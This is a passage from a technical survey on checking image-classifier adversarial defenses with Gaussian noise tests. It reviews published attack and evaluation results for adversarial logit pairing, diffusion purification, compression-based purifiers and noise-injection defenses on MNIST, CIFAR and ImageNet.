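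A tester could try to match the noise to the claim by changing each pixel by an amount drawn uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3. This noise would never push a black pixel past the learned thresholds, but it would not be a useful check, because the ordinary network would make too few errors for any defense to reduce them sharply. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.17, and the ordinary network already classifies 96.9% of images correctly at a standard deviation of 0.3.

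## Adversarial logit pairing, which resisted corruptions but not attack

The MNIST network resists attack but fails the noise check. Adversarial logit pairing, a defense that three Google Brain researchers proposed in 2018, may show the opposite mistake, a false pass. Attackers reduced its accuracy on ImageNet photographs to almost zero, yet networks trained with it perform well under noise and many other ordinary disturbances.

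### The penalty and the claim

A classifier computes one score for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest. Adversarial training teaches a network to label an attacked photograph of a cat "cat", but it doesn't link the attacked photograph to the particular clean one it came from. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty for any difference between the two sets of logits. For $m$ clean images $x_i$ and their attacked versions $\tilde x_i$, the network minimizes

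$$J+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D\big(f(x_i),f(\tilde x_i)\big)$$

where $f$ gives the logits, $D$ is an $L_2$ measure of their difference, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. $J$ is the usual adversarial training loss, in this case on a mixture of clean and attacked images.

They trained an Inception-v3 network on ImageNet this way, which took about six days on about 50 processors. Their attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, ran for at most ten steps, and were designed to produce a specific wrong label. Under the most damaging attack, the network was 27.9% accurate, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defense. Its accuracy on clean images was 72%.

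### The attack

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan's team had released. According to the notes with their code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, it was a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps, with the same budget of 16/255 and random target labels. The network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and gave the target label for 98.6%. When the attack counted any wrong label as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

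They also plotted the loss around individual test images, along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. Near some images, the defended network had a lower and "bumpier" loss surface than an ordinary network. PGD needed more steps to cross this surface but still reached an error. This is a mild form of gradient masking, and someone who ran the attack for only ten steps would mistake it for robustness.

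The break has two limitations. Kannan's team accepted the result, but replied that the figures in their paper came from other networks, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues also attacked a network that had learned its labels from clean images only, so attacked images influenced its training only through the penalty. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) that the original paper mainly recommends learning labels from both clean and attacked images. The 0.6% and the 27.9% were therefore measured on different versions of the defense.

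### Fewer changes of label

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the corruption benchmark used for many of the noise results in earlier sections. The paper also includes a second benchmark, made of short image sequences with ten kinds of perturbation. Two of these add faint noise, and the others include sliding the picture sideways a pixel at a time, tilting it, and brightening it.

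Their main measure is the flip probability, which is how often the predicted label changes. For most perturbations they compare each frame with the one before it. For noise they compare each noisy frame with the clean image, so for $m$ sequences of $n$ frames

$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\,c(x^{(i)}_j)\neq c(x^{(i)}_1)\,\big]$$

where $c$ is the predicted class and $x^{(i)}_1$ the clean image. The other measure, the top-5 distance, compares the network's five most likely classes between frames. It adds up how many places each class has moved, and stops counting once a class has left the top five. Swapping the two most likely classes costs 2 points, and reversing the whole list costs 12.

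Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a publicly available ResNet-50 fine-tuned with adversarial logit pairing on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet with small pictures. Averaged over the ten perturbations, its flip probability was 41% lower and its top-5 distance 40% lower. They knew that attackers had broken the defense, but argued that this was no reason to dismiss it for ordinary perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues cite them as finding that adversarial training improves corruption robustness on Tiny ImageNet. If Gilmer and colleagues meant this defense, part of their supporting evidence came from a method that had already failed under attack.

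Neither measure counts errors. For example, a network that gives every frame the same wrong label gets a perfect score on flip probability. A noisy image can be misclassified only if the clean image was misclassified or the predicted label flipped, so the error rate under noise is at most the clean error rate plus the flip probability. A lower flip probability therefore limits how many errors noise can add, but the clean error rate may have risen.

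The attacked images probably help make the labels stable, in addition to any effect of the penalty on differing logits. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried stability training, which penalizes differences between a network's outputs for clean and randomly perturbed images. On full ImageNet it barely helped, lowering the average flip rate from 58% to 57% of an older reference network's rate. However, the two experiments used different datasets and networks.

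A reduction of 41% is also smaller than it sounds. On the full ImageNet version of the benchmark, an ordinary ResNet-50 changes its label on about 14% of frames with Gaussian noise. Reducing that by 41% gives 8.2%, and in the half-space model

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.082)}{\Phi^{-1}(0.14)}\approx 1.28$$

so the boundary would have moved only 28% further away. Doubling the distance would have brought the rate down to 1.5%. On the strong reading of the noise check, which requires a sharp fall, a result like this would count against a claim of large gains in robustness. It would pass only on the weak reading.

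Mosbach and colleagues attacked what is probably the same network, a Tiny ImageNet model from Kannan's release. Its accuracy was 72.0% on clean images and 31.8% under a ten-step attack. With 400 steps it fell to 10.0%, and with 100 random restarts to 3.6%. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.4%. If the networks are the same, this is the closest any single model comes to a false pass. However, Kannan's team had first trained the model on full ImageNet. If the comparison network in the stability test lacked that extra training, some of the 41% may come from the training rather than the defense.

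### A direct measurement in noise

In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured the error of a logit-paired network in Gaussian noise to compare it with their own method. They trained a 26-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with Kannan's procedure and recommended settings. The table gives test error at three of the benchmark's five noise levels, and at the most severe level of fog and of contrast change.

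| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Mildest noise | Middle noise | Heaviest noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.9% | 21.7% | 42.2% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 16.5% | about 17% | 20.0% | 22.7% | 64.8% | 73.6% |

The heaviest noise adds about 42 percentage points of error to the ordinary network and 6 to the logit-paired one. The logit-paired network clearly passes the noise check on either reading, much like Madry's CIFAR-10 network, which also does badly in fog and contrast changes. Its advantage is small in the mildest noise because the defense nearly doubles the error on clean images.

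This result is a false pass only if the network is weak under attack, and Sun and colleagues did not attack it. The closest evidence comes from Mosbach's team, who trained other CIFAR-10 networks with the same method.

### Some robustness, but less than claimed

Mosbach and colleagues also studied two methods from Kannan's paper that take less computation and need no attacked images. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two random clean images, usually of different classes. Logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Each entry below gives accuracy under PGD with default settings, followed by accuracy under the strongest PGD attack they tried. The budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other datasets.

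| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 3.9% → 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, labels from clean images | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial training, half the images attacked | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
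| The same with logit pairing | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |

The two methods that need little computation mainly obstruct the attack. Their loss surfaces have many local maxima where PGD gets stuck, and on MNIST it took 10,000 random restarts of 200 steps each to get past them. For the 1,000 test images, that is up to two billion gradient computations per network. An attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs did not get past them, and logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy against it.

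The noise check couldn't have been trusted here, although a check that needs little compute and ignores gradients would have been very useful. Kannan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images for both methods, and Mosbach's team did the same, at $\sigma = 0.5$ on MNIST. These two methods are therefore more likely than adversarial logit pairing to pass the check without resisting attack, but confirming this would require measuring their error under noise.

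Adversarial logit pairing did better. On CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7% accuracy under attack, more than adversarial training alone, and increasing the attack from one restart to 100 lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point. With 1,000 test images the standard error is about one point, so the gains of three or four points in the table are probably more than chance, while the differences on MNIST may not be. On Tiny ImageNet the penalty helped only when combined with adversarial training. When every training image was attacked, it raised accuracy under attack by just 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gains are real or come from loss surfaces that even their strongest attack could not handle.

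Judging from similar networks, the CIFAR-10 network that passed the noise test was probably somewhat robust to attack. If so, the test correctly indicated that the method had improved robustness, even though a default attack would have overstated that robustness by a factor of two.

### How a network can pass and still be broken

Like noise training, logit pairing could move errors farther from the original images and still leave them within the attacker's limit, which in these experiments was very large compared with the starting distances. The ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested kept only 18% accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 0.001, and 16/255 is about 63 times as large. A defense that increased those distances tenfold would easily pass the noise check, but most images would still have an error well within 16/255. Engstrom and colleagues write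 that robustness had not increased, but their example is that both networks have roughly 0% accuracy at 16/255, which does not rule out a gain at smaller limits.

Passing the noise test therefore can't confirm a figure such as 27.9% accuracy at 16/255, and the test is even less informative here because the conversion between $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances is loose.

A more serious problem than partial robustness is that a network could classify noisy images perfectly and still have no adversarial robustness. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere except in a tiny pocket 0.1 away from each image. Noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ lands much farther away than that, so the noise error is essentially zero, yet an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can fool the classifier every time. Reducing the noise to length 0.1 doesn't help, because the pocket takes up a negligible share of the possible directions. Nothing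 shows that logit-paired networks have such pockets, but the noise check could not detect them if they did.

Even if one network passes the check, another trained in the same way may fail it. TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, similarly penalizes differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) used it to train ten networks on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), changing only the random seed. Seven of the ten showed signs of gradient masking. One of these seven kept 28.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack, while an unaffected network kept 24.4% and 20.3%. With a heavier penalty and the same batch size, none of ten runs showed these signs.

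Measuring the noise error of such pairs would test the check more cleanly than comparing logit-paired networks across three datasets, because the two networks in each pair differ only by chance. The tester would have to leave out the remedy Li and colleagues propose, adding Gaussian noise to the training images whenever masking appears.

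## Diffusion purification, which rewrites the input before classifying it

The ImageNet filters failed the noise check partly because they were poor at removing heavy Gaussian noise. Diffusion models are much better at it. A diffusion model is a neural network, used mainly to generate images, that learns from photographs with Gaussian noise added at every level from faint to overwhelming. Its task is to predict the noise so that a program can subtract it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a defense called DiffPure. It works in three stages:

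1. Add Gaussian noise to the incoming image.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps with the diffusion model.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

The noise in the first stage is supposed to drown any adversarial change, so that the second stage removes both together. For an image $x$ and a standard normal draw $\epsilon$, the noisy image is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

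where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-10 DiffPure stops at step 100, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.90. Diffusion models scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so on the 0-to-1 scale the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16. The formula also fades the image by about 5%, which makes the noise level about 0.17 relative to the image. This moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 9 in the $L_2$ norm, whereas an attack with a budget of 8/255 moves it by about 1.

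In the standard version of the second stage, DDPM, the program adds a little fresh noise after each removal step. A variant called DDIM adds none. With either version, the same image comes out differently each time because the first stage is random.

### Why the noise error should be low

DiffPure's accuracy on clean images already measures how well its second and third stages handle noise. If a tester built a defense from those two stages alone and gave it images with Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.17$, the diffusion model would receive the same input as when DiffPure processes a clean image, apart from the slight fading. The accuracy would therefore equal DiffPure's clean accuracy, which is between 86% and 90% in most tests. By comparison, the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network of Gilmer and colleagues scored 77.5% at $\sigma = 0.15$, and the ordinary ResNet-18 in *PRBench* scored about 29%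 in noise half that strong.

A noise check on the complete defense would add the tester's noise to DiffPure's own. Independent Gaussian noise adds in squares, so the total level is

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+0.17^2}$$

At $\sigma = 0.05$ the total noise is 0.177, only 4% more than the diffusion model receives for a clean image. At $\sigma = 0.1$ it is 0.197, or 16% more. An undefended network makes many errors at that level, but DiffPure should make few beyond its usual ones. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the total is 0.30, and DiffPure would stop removing noise too early because it always starts denoising from step 100. The error curve should therefore stay nearly flat through the range where noise checks are most useful and rise only at higher noise levels. This is an inference from how DiffPure works, since the accuracy figures above were measured with only the noise that DiffPure itself adds.

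Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, came close to testing it. They added uniform noise to CIFAR-10 images, purified them with a DDPM model and measured the $L_2$ distance to the clean image. (Their table labels two of the noise strengths too low, but the distances show which ones they used.)

| Standard deviation of the noise | Distance before purification | Distance after purification |
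|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.07 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.14 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.29 | 16.1 | 9.3 |

When the noise becomes about four times as strong, from 0.018 to 0.07, the purified image is hardly any further from the original image. The purifier removes nearly all of the additional noise, so the classifier should do about as well at 0.07 as at 0.018. Above 0.07 the distance grows, as the calculation suggests.

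Low error under noise is not independent evidence for the defense, because the diffusion model was trained on noise. This is true even though a developer could truthfully report that the classifier was not.

### How the accuracy under attack fell

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A gradient through DiffPure passes back through about a hundred runs of a large network, and storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. They avoided storing them by estimating the gradient with a second equation, solved backwards, but this estimate weakened the attack.

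Liu and Wei report that Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, recommended PGD with EOT and the full gradient, and put the accuracy at 46.84%. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. Accuracy was 45.83% on 512 images with 200 PGD steps, each averaging 20 gradients. Doubling the steps or the number of gradients made no real difference. *ADBM* lists 51.13% for Lee and Kim's evaluation, so that figure and the 46.84% probably come from different classifiers behind the same purifier.

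BPDA, which had broken the older filters, left 81.40%, probably because DiffPure's output differs too much from its input for the usual stand-in.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, then gave the attacker the random draws as well. They used the same procedure with a smaller DDPM model, so their lowest figure, 16.80%, was not measured on DiffPure's own network. All figures below are for an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

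| Purifier | Attack | Random draws the attacker knows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | AutoAttack, estimated gradients | None | 70.64% |
| DiffPure | PGD with EOT, full gradients | None | 46.84% |
| DiffPure with DDPM steps | PGD with EOT, 200 steps, 20 gradients each | None | 45.83% |
| Smaller DDPM model | PGD with EOT, 20 steps, 10 gradients each | None | 47.27% |
| Smaller DDPM model | PGD | Noise added in the first stage | 45.41% |
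| Smaller DDPM model | PGD | Noise added during removal | 35.25% |
| Smaller DDPM model | PGD | All | 16.80% |

The drop from 70.64% to about 46% corrects an overestimate, because only the attack improved while the attacker's knowledge and budget stayed the same. The drop from 47.27% to 16.80% comes from giving the attacker more knowledge. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic if the attacker learns the seed of the random number generator. Otherwise, the test measures how much protection remains without the randomness.

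They also found an error in the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized defenses. It counted a perturbation as successful after a single wrong answer, even if most other random draws gave the right one. Correcting this lowered their figure for DiffPure from 62.11% to 56.25%.

A check that takes little compute would be especially valuable for defenses like this one. The attack by Li and colleagues runs the diffusion model $200\times20\times100=400{,}000$ times per image, not counting the backward passes, while testing one noisy copy takes 100 runs. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight GPUs to attack 1,024 images.

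### What purification does to an attacked image

Liu and Wei found that DiffPure moves attacked images farther from the clean originals, so its robustness does not come from restoring the clean image. PGD moved CIFAR-10 images by an average of 1.08, and after purification they were 3.64 from the clean image. The largest change to any pixel value rose from 0.03 to 0.32. Similarity to the originals on SSIM, a measure intended to reflect human perception, fell from 0.97 to 0.80. The pattern was the same with DDIM and ImageNet models, and with small random perturbations in place of attacks.

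Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own randomness. When Liu and Wei purified one clean image repeatedly, the results lay about 3.3 from their average. They then fixed every random draw and purified many slightly perturbed copies of the image. The copies lay about 1.00 from their average before purification and 0.24 from their new average afterwards. With fixed draws, then, the purifier moves the whole neighbourhood of an image and shrinks it to about a quarter of its size.

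The shrinking does protect the classifier, because a smaller change reaches it. Nearly all the shrinking happens while the model removes noise. The first stage shrinks perturbations by at most a tenth, and leaving it out raised accuracy under a fixed-draw attack from 23.7% to 34.9%. More removal steps also help. With 10 steps, the purifier shrank random perturbations to 0.55 of their original size and accuracy was 0.1%. With 150 steps, it shrank them to 0.20 of their original size and accuracy was 35.3%.

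Liu and Wei therefore split the measured robustness in two:

$$\text{accuracy under attack}=\text{accuracy with fixed draws}+\text{remainder due to randomness}$$

For their DDPM purifier, PGD with EOT left 59.3% accuracy and the fixed-draw attack left 23.7%, a difference of about 36 percentage points. Both figures are higher than those Liu and colleagues reported for a similar purifier, probably because the PGD steps were so small that forty of them could cross the allowed range only once.

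They attribute the remainder to poor attack gradients. Two attacks on the same image, computed for different random draws, had an average correlation of only 0.08. EOT raised an attack's correlation with the best attack for the test-time draw to 0.17. In their experiments, attacks that correlated more strongly with the best one left a smaller remainder. But no attack had a correlation between 0.2 and 1, so the relationship is untested over most of its range.

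It is debatable whether this is gradient masking. Perhaps no single perturbation works for most of the draws, in which case the randomness does protect against an attacker who cannot predict it. Liu and colleagues argue for this because a perturbation they computed for 128 known draws at once raised the loss much less than one made for a single draw. But they used a one-step attack and measured loss on only 128 images, so their result doesn't rule out a better perturbation.

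The remainder can also grow without the purifier getting any better at removing attacks. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) replaced an increasing share of the predicted noise at each step with fresh noise. Accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily and was highest when all of the noise was fresh. They interpreted this as stronger robustness, but accuracy would rise in the same way if the attack became less effective at handling the added randomness. An evaluation with fixed draws could distinguish between these explanations, but a noise check could not.

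### A limit from the isoperimetric inequality

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to typical noisy copies of an image, and an attacker who knows the noise from DiffPure's first stage is attacking one particular noisy copy. This helps explain why knowing the random draws makes such a difference.

Fix the noise added during removal as well. The second and third stages are then a deterministic classifier of noisy images. If this classifier mislabels a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, with $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the copies have an error within an $L_2$ distance of

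$$-0.17\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For $\mu = 1\%$ this is 0.40, which is inside the common $L_2$ budget of 0.5. For the typical copy to be more than 0.5 from an error, $\mu$ would have to be below about 0.2%. (This ignores the rule that the attacked pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.)

DiffPure mislabels 10% to 14% of clean images on average. Many images may have much lower error rates than that, so the bound doesn't give an accuracy for the whole test set. It also applies only to $L_2$ attacks, not $L_\infty$ attacks. Still, improving the diffusion model can't provide much $L_2$ robustness against an attacker who knows the random draws unless it also makes errors on clean images extremely rare.

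The same noise measurement thus supports two conclusions. An error rate of 10% to 14% at $\sigma = 0.17$ is a large improvement over an undefended network, and DiffPure would pass the noise check on either reading. But in absolute terms, the error rate is still high enough that, for many images, most noisy copies lie very close to an error.

### What the check measures in a purified classifier

For an ordinary classifier, low error under noise suggests that the decision boundary has moved away from the image. With a purifier in front, the error can be low even if the classifier's own boundary hasn't moved, because the check measures the purifier and classifier together, and the purifier was built to remove this kind of noise.

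The pass would be correct in that DiffPure keeps about 46% accuracy under an attack that reduces an undefended network's accuracy to zero, but it would be a false pass if taken as support for the original claim of 70.64%. The check also seems unable to rank purifiers. In the following results from Liu and Wei, the clean accuracies are also the accuracies in Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.17$.

| CIFAR-10 purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, fixed draws |
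|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 85.5% | 23.7% |
| DDIM | 87.5% | 10.9% |

DDIM does slightly better in noise but keeps less than half as much accuracy under attack. In another example, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a DDPM model on adversarial changes reshaped to look like Gaussian noise, which raised accuracy under PGD with EOT from 47.27% to 51.46%. The fine-tuning also improved accuracy when the attacker knew the random draws. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 85.94% to 85.64%, so a noise measurement would have shown no improvement.

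A different measurement with random noise does follow robustness. Liu and Wei fixed the draws, added a small random change $\eta$ to an image, and computed how much the purifier $f$ shrank it:

$$r=\frac{\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

Next they measured how large an attack the classifier alone could withstand on each purified clean image. If the purifier shrinks every perturbation by the factor $r$, the defense should work on images where the classifier withstands an attack of $r$ times the budget. This rule predicted 26.0% accuracy for DDPM and 10.6% for DDIM, close to the measured values of 23.7% and 10.9%. For the purifier without the first stage, it predicted 40.9% against a measured 34.9%.

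This takes little computation and needs no gradient through the purifier. But $r$ is an average over random directions, and an attacker can choose the direction. Liu and Wei's analysis suggests that diffusion models mostly shrink changes that make an image look unlike a photograph, and preserve changes that turn one plausible photograph into another. Attackers making some use of the preserved changes would explain the two overestimates. The prediction also covers only the part of robustness that remains when the random draws are fixed.

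### Noise the purifier was not trained on

Testing with non-Gaussian noise is unlikely to solve this problem if only the distribution of each pixel's noise changes. DiffPure adds its own Gaussian noise, which is much stronger than faint uniform or speckle noise, so the diffusion model still receives an input very close to its training data.

Fog and contrast changes are truly unfamiliar and reveal networks that have specialized in noise. On ImageNet, the noise-trained network of Gilmer and colleagues had 39.6% accuracy in the heaviest fog, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary network. Unfortunately, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also fails this test, with 44.2% accuracy in the heaviest fog compared with 76.6% for the ordinary one.

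Gaussian noise that is correlated between neighbouring pixels might be a better choice. It looks like soft blotches instead of grain, and a denoiser trained on independent noise may treat the blotches as part of the picture. The half-space argument still applies. If the noise has covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and $u$ is the unit vector pointing straight at a flat boundary at distance $d$, the noise error is

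$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-d}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma u}}\right)$$

For independent noise the square root is $\sigma$. For correlated noise it depends on $u$, so a defense could change its noise error by rotating the boundary without changing the boundary's distance from the input. Gilmer's team used an extreme case on MNIST, noise confined to 100 principal components. Anyone relying on such a test would first have to try it on purifiers and adversarially trained networks whose robustness is already well measured.

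### How a file format can reverse the result

JPEG compression can accidentally change noise so that it no longer resembles the noise a network was trained on. This happened with the noise-trained ImageNet network, which scored 57% on the heaviest Gaussian noise when the noise was added in memory, but 10% on the benchmark's JPEG files. In one example, the network labelled a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed version "submarine" with 52% confidence.

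The averages over all five noise levels show what this does to a comparison between two networks.

| ImageNet network | Gaussian noise added in memory | Same noise, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Trained on noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

JPEG compression lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by about 4 percentage points and the noise-trained network's by 27. Noise training appears very successful when the images are tested in memory, but its advantage almost disappears when they are read from the compressed files. The noise-trained network had apparently learned to ignore the fine grain of independent noise, which compression alters.

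A tester could deliberately compress the noisy images before giving them to the defense. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the low noise error depended on one exact kind of noise. DiffPure might not show such a drop, because the noise it adds might cover the compression artifacts. The test could also be unfair to sound defenses, since the robust ImageNet networks that Rusak and colleagues tested did no better than ordinary ones on the same JPEG files. At a minimum, a report of noise error should state whether the tester saved the noisy images before classifying them, and in what format.

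### Purifying by compressing the image

Compression has also returned as a defense. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested neural networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it before classification. Some are trained only to keep the reconstruction close to the original. Others are also trained for realism, filling in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where compression has removed the real detail. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under the strongest attack tried on each method.

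| Compression method | 4/255, less realistic | 4/255, more realistic | 8/255, less realistic | 8/255, more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | – | 0.2% | – |
| Hyperprior and its realistic version, HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% |

The more realistic version always did better. These methods have no randomness, so an attacker needs neither EOT nor knowledge of random draws. Räber and colleagues tried both PGD with full access and BPDA with a second network trained to imitate the compressor, and concluded that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference. However, most of their attacks ran for only ten PGD steps, far fewer than were needed to evaluate adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet. They also tested MRIC, which has the highest figures, only with PGD.

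Their explanation, that realistic images are inherently harder to attack, also fits poorly with the results for diffusion models. Liu and Wei measured realism with a standard score that compares purified images as a group with real ones, and found no consistent relation between realism and robustness. When they left out DiffPure's first stage and increased the removal steps from 20 to 150, the images became less realistic by this score, but accuracy under a fixed-draw attack rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. Realism may make compressors more robust without explaining robustness in general, or it may only make a ten-step attack less effective.

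A noise check should be more informative for these compressors than for DiffPure, because nobody trained them to remove Gaussian noise. However, independent noise in every pixel takes many bits to store, so a compressor with a limited number of bits has to discard most of it or replace it with invented texture. The bit limit alone could still account for some reduction in noise error, even if the classifier behind the compressor is no harder to attack.

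## Defenses that randomize their predictions

DiffPure can give one image different labels on different runs, and so can random resizing and padding. A classifier like this has no single error set. Each random draw $r$ gives an ordinary classifier with its own error set, and a point can belong to some of these sets but not others. What a point $x$ with true label $y$ does have is a probability of error:

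$$q(x)=\Pr_r\big[f(x;r)\neq y\big]$$

"Noise error" therefore needs a definition before anyone can measure it. There are three natural choices:

- Single-draw error comes from running the classifier once on each noisy image. On average it equals the mean of $q$.
- Voting error comes from running the classifier many times on each noisy image and scoring the most common label. If all wrong labels count as one, the vote is wrong wherever $q$ exceeds one half.
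- Repeated-query error counts a mistake if any of $N$ runs on the same noisy image is wrong, which happens with probability $1-(1-q)^N$.

Suppose a single draw misclassifies each noisy image with probability $q=5\%$, and the draws are independent. A majority vote over three draws is wrong 0.7% of the time, and a vote over a hundred is practically never wrong. But the chance that at least one of 20 draws is wrong is 64%.

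A single-draw error of 5% can also arise when one noisy image in twenty fails on every draw and the rest never fail. All three definitions then give 5%. To tell the cases apart, the tester has to run the defense repeatedly on the same noisy image.

The result of a noise check can depend on how error is defined for a randomized classifier. Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary at distance 0.25 from an image, and a "defense" only adds Gaussian noise of level 0.1 to each input. If the tester adds noise at $\sigma=0.25$, the undefended classifier has an error of 15.9%. The defended classifier's error on a single draw is 17.7%, because the two noises combine. Its error by a vote over many draws is still 15.9%, because the defense's noise is symmetric and cancels out. If each noisy image is queried 20 times, about 40% of them are misclassified at least once. Only the voting error is the right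 measure here, because the vote has the same boundary as the undefended classifier.

### Parametric Noise Injection

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, put the randomness inside the network. In its main version, the defense replaces each weight $v$ in a layer with

$$\tilde v=v+\alpha\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise. The network learns one $\alpha$ per layer. Under ordinary training every $\alpha$ shrank below 0.01, presumably because noise makes the training images harder to fit. Rakin's team therefore combined the method with adversarial training and kept the noise on while generating the attacks. Some of the early layers then learned much stronger noise, with $\alpha$ as high as 0.77.

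On CIFAR-10, a small ResNet with adversarial training alone had 39.1% accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255. Noise injection raised this to 45.9% and also slightly improved accuracy on clean images. Turning the noise off at test time lowered accuracy under attack to 31.5%, below the 39.1% from adversarial training alone, so the weights by themselves had become easier to attack.

Rakin and colleagues concluded that the noise wasn't only masking the gradient. Their defense showed none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, and it still outperformed plain adversarial training when they raised the number of PGD steps to 100. But each step followed the gradient for a single draw of the noise, and taking more steps does not replace averaging the gradient over many draws.

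In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) attacked two models with averaged gradients. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on all 1,000. Their attack ran for ten PGD steps from five starting points, averaging 25 gradients per step for the ResNet and 5 for the transformer.

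| Network and $L_\infty$ budget | Adversarial training alone | With injected noise, PGD | With injected noise, PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |

At 2/255, the ResNet's apparent gain of five percentage points becomes a loss of three, and at 4/255 an apparent gain of ten becomes a loss of six. The accuracies in the last column are upper limits, since averaging more gradients might lower them further. Popovic and colleagues conclude that the absence of the five warning signs does not rule out gradient masking, and they recommend always including an attack that averages gradients.

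Neither team measured accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise, so whether this defense passes the noise check is unknown. The right baseline for that check is the adversarially trained network without injected noise. Adversarial training usually lowers noise error on CIFAR-10, so in a comparison with an ordinary network, an improvement that came from adversarial training would be attributed to the injected noise.

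The check would have little power in a comparison with that baseline. The claimed gain was only five to ten percentage points over a network that was already robust, so even a sound defense might lower the noise error just slightly, and a tester couldn't reasonably demand the sharp fall that the strong reading requires. One version of the method also adds noise to the input image during training, which would make the check unreliable for the same reason it is unreliable for any network trained with noise.

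### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, claimed much larger gains without any adversarial training. Their defense has three parts:

1. It makes four copies of a CIFAR image at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4, and adds random noise, shifts, and changes of contrast and colour to each. It then scales them all back to full size and stacks them into one input.
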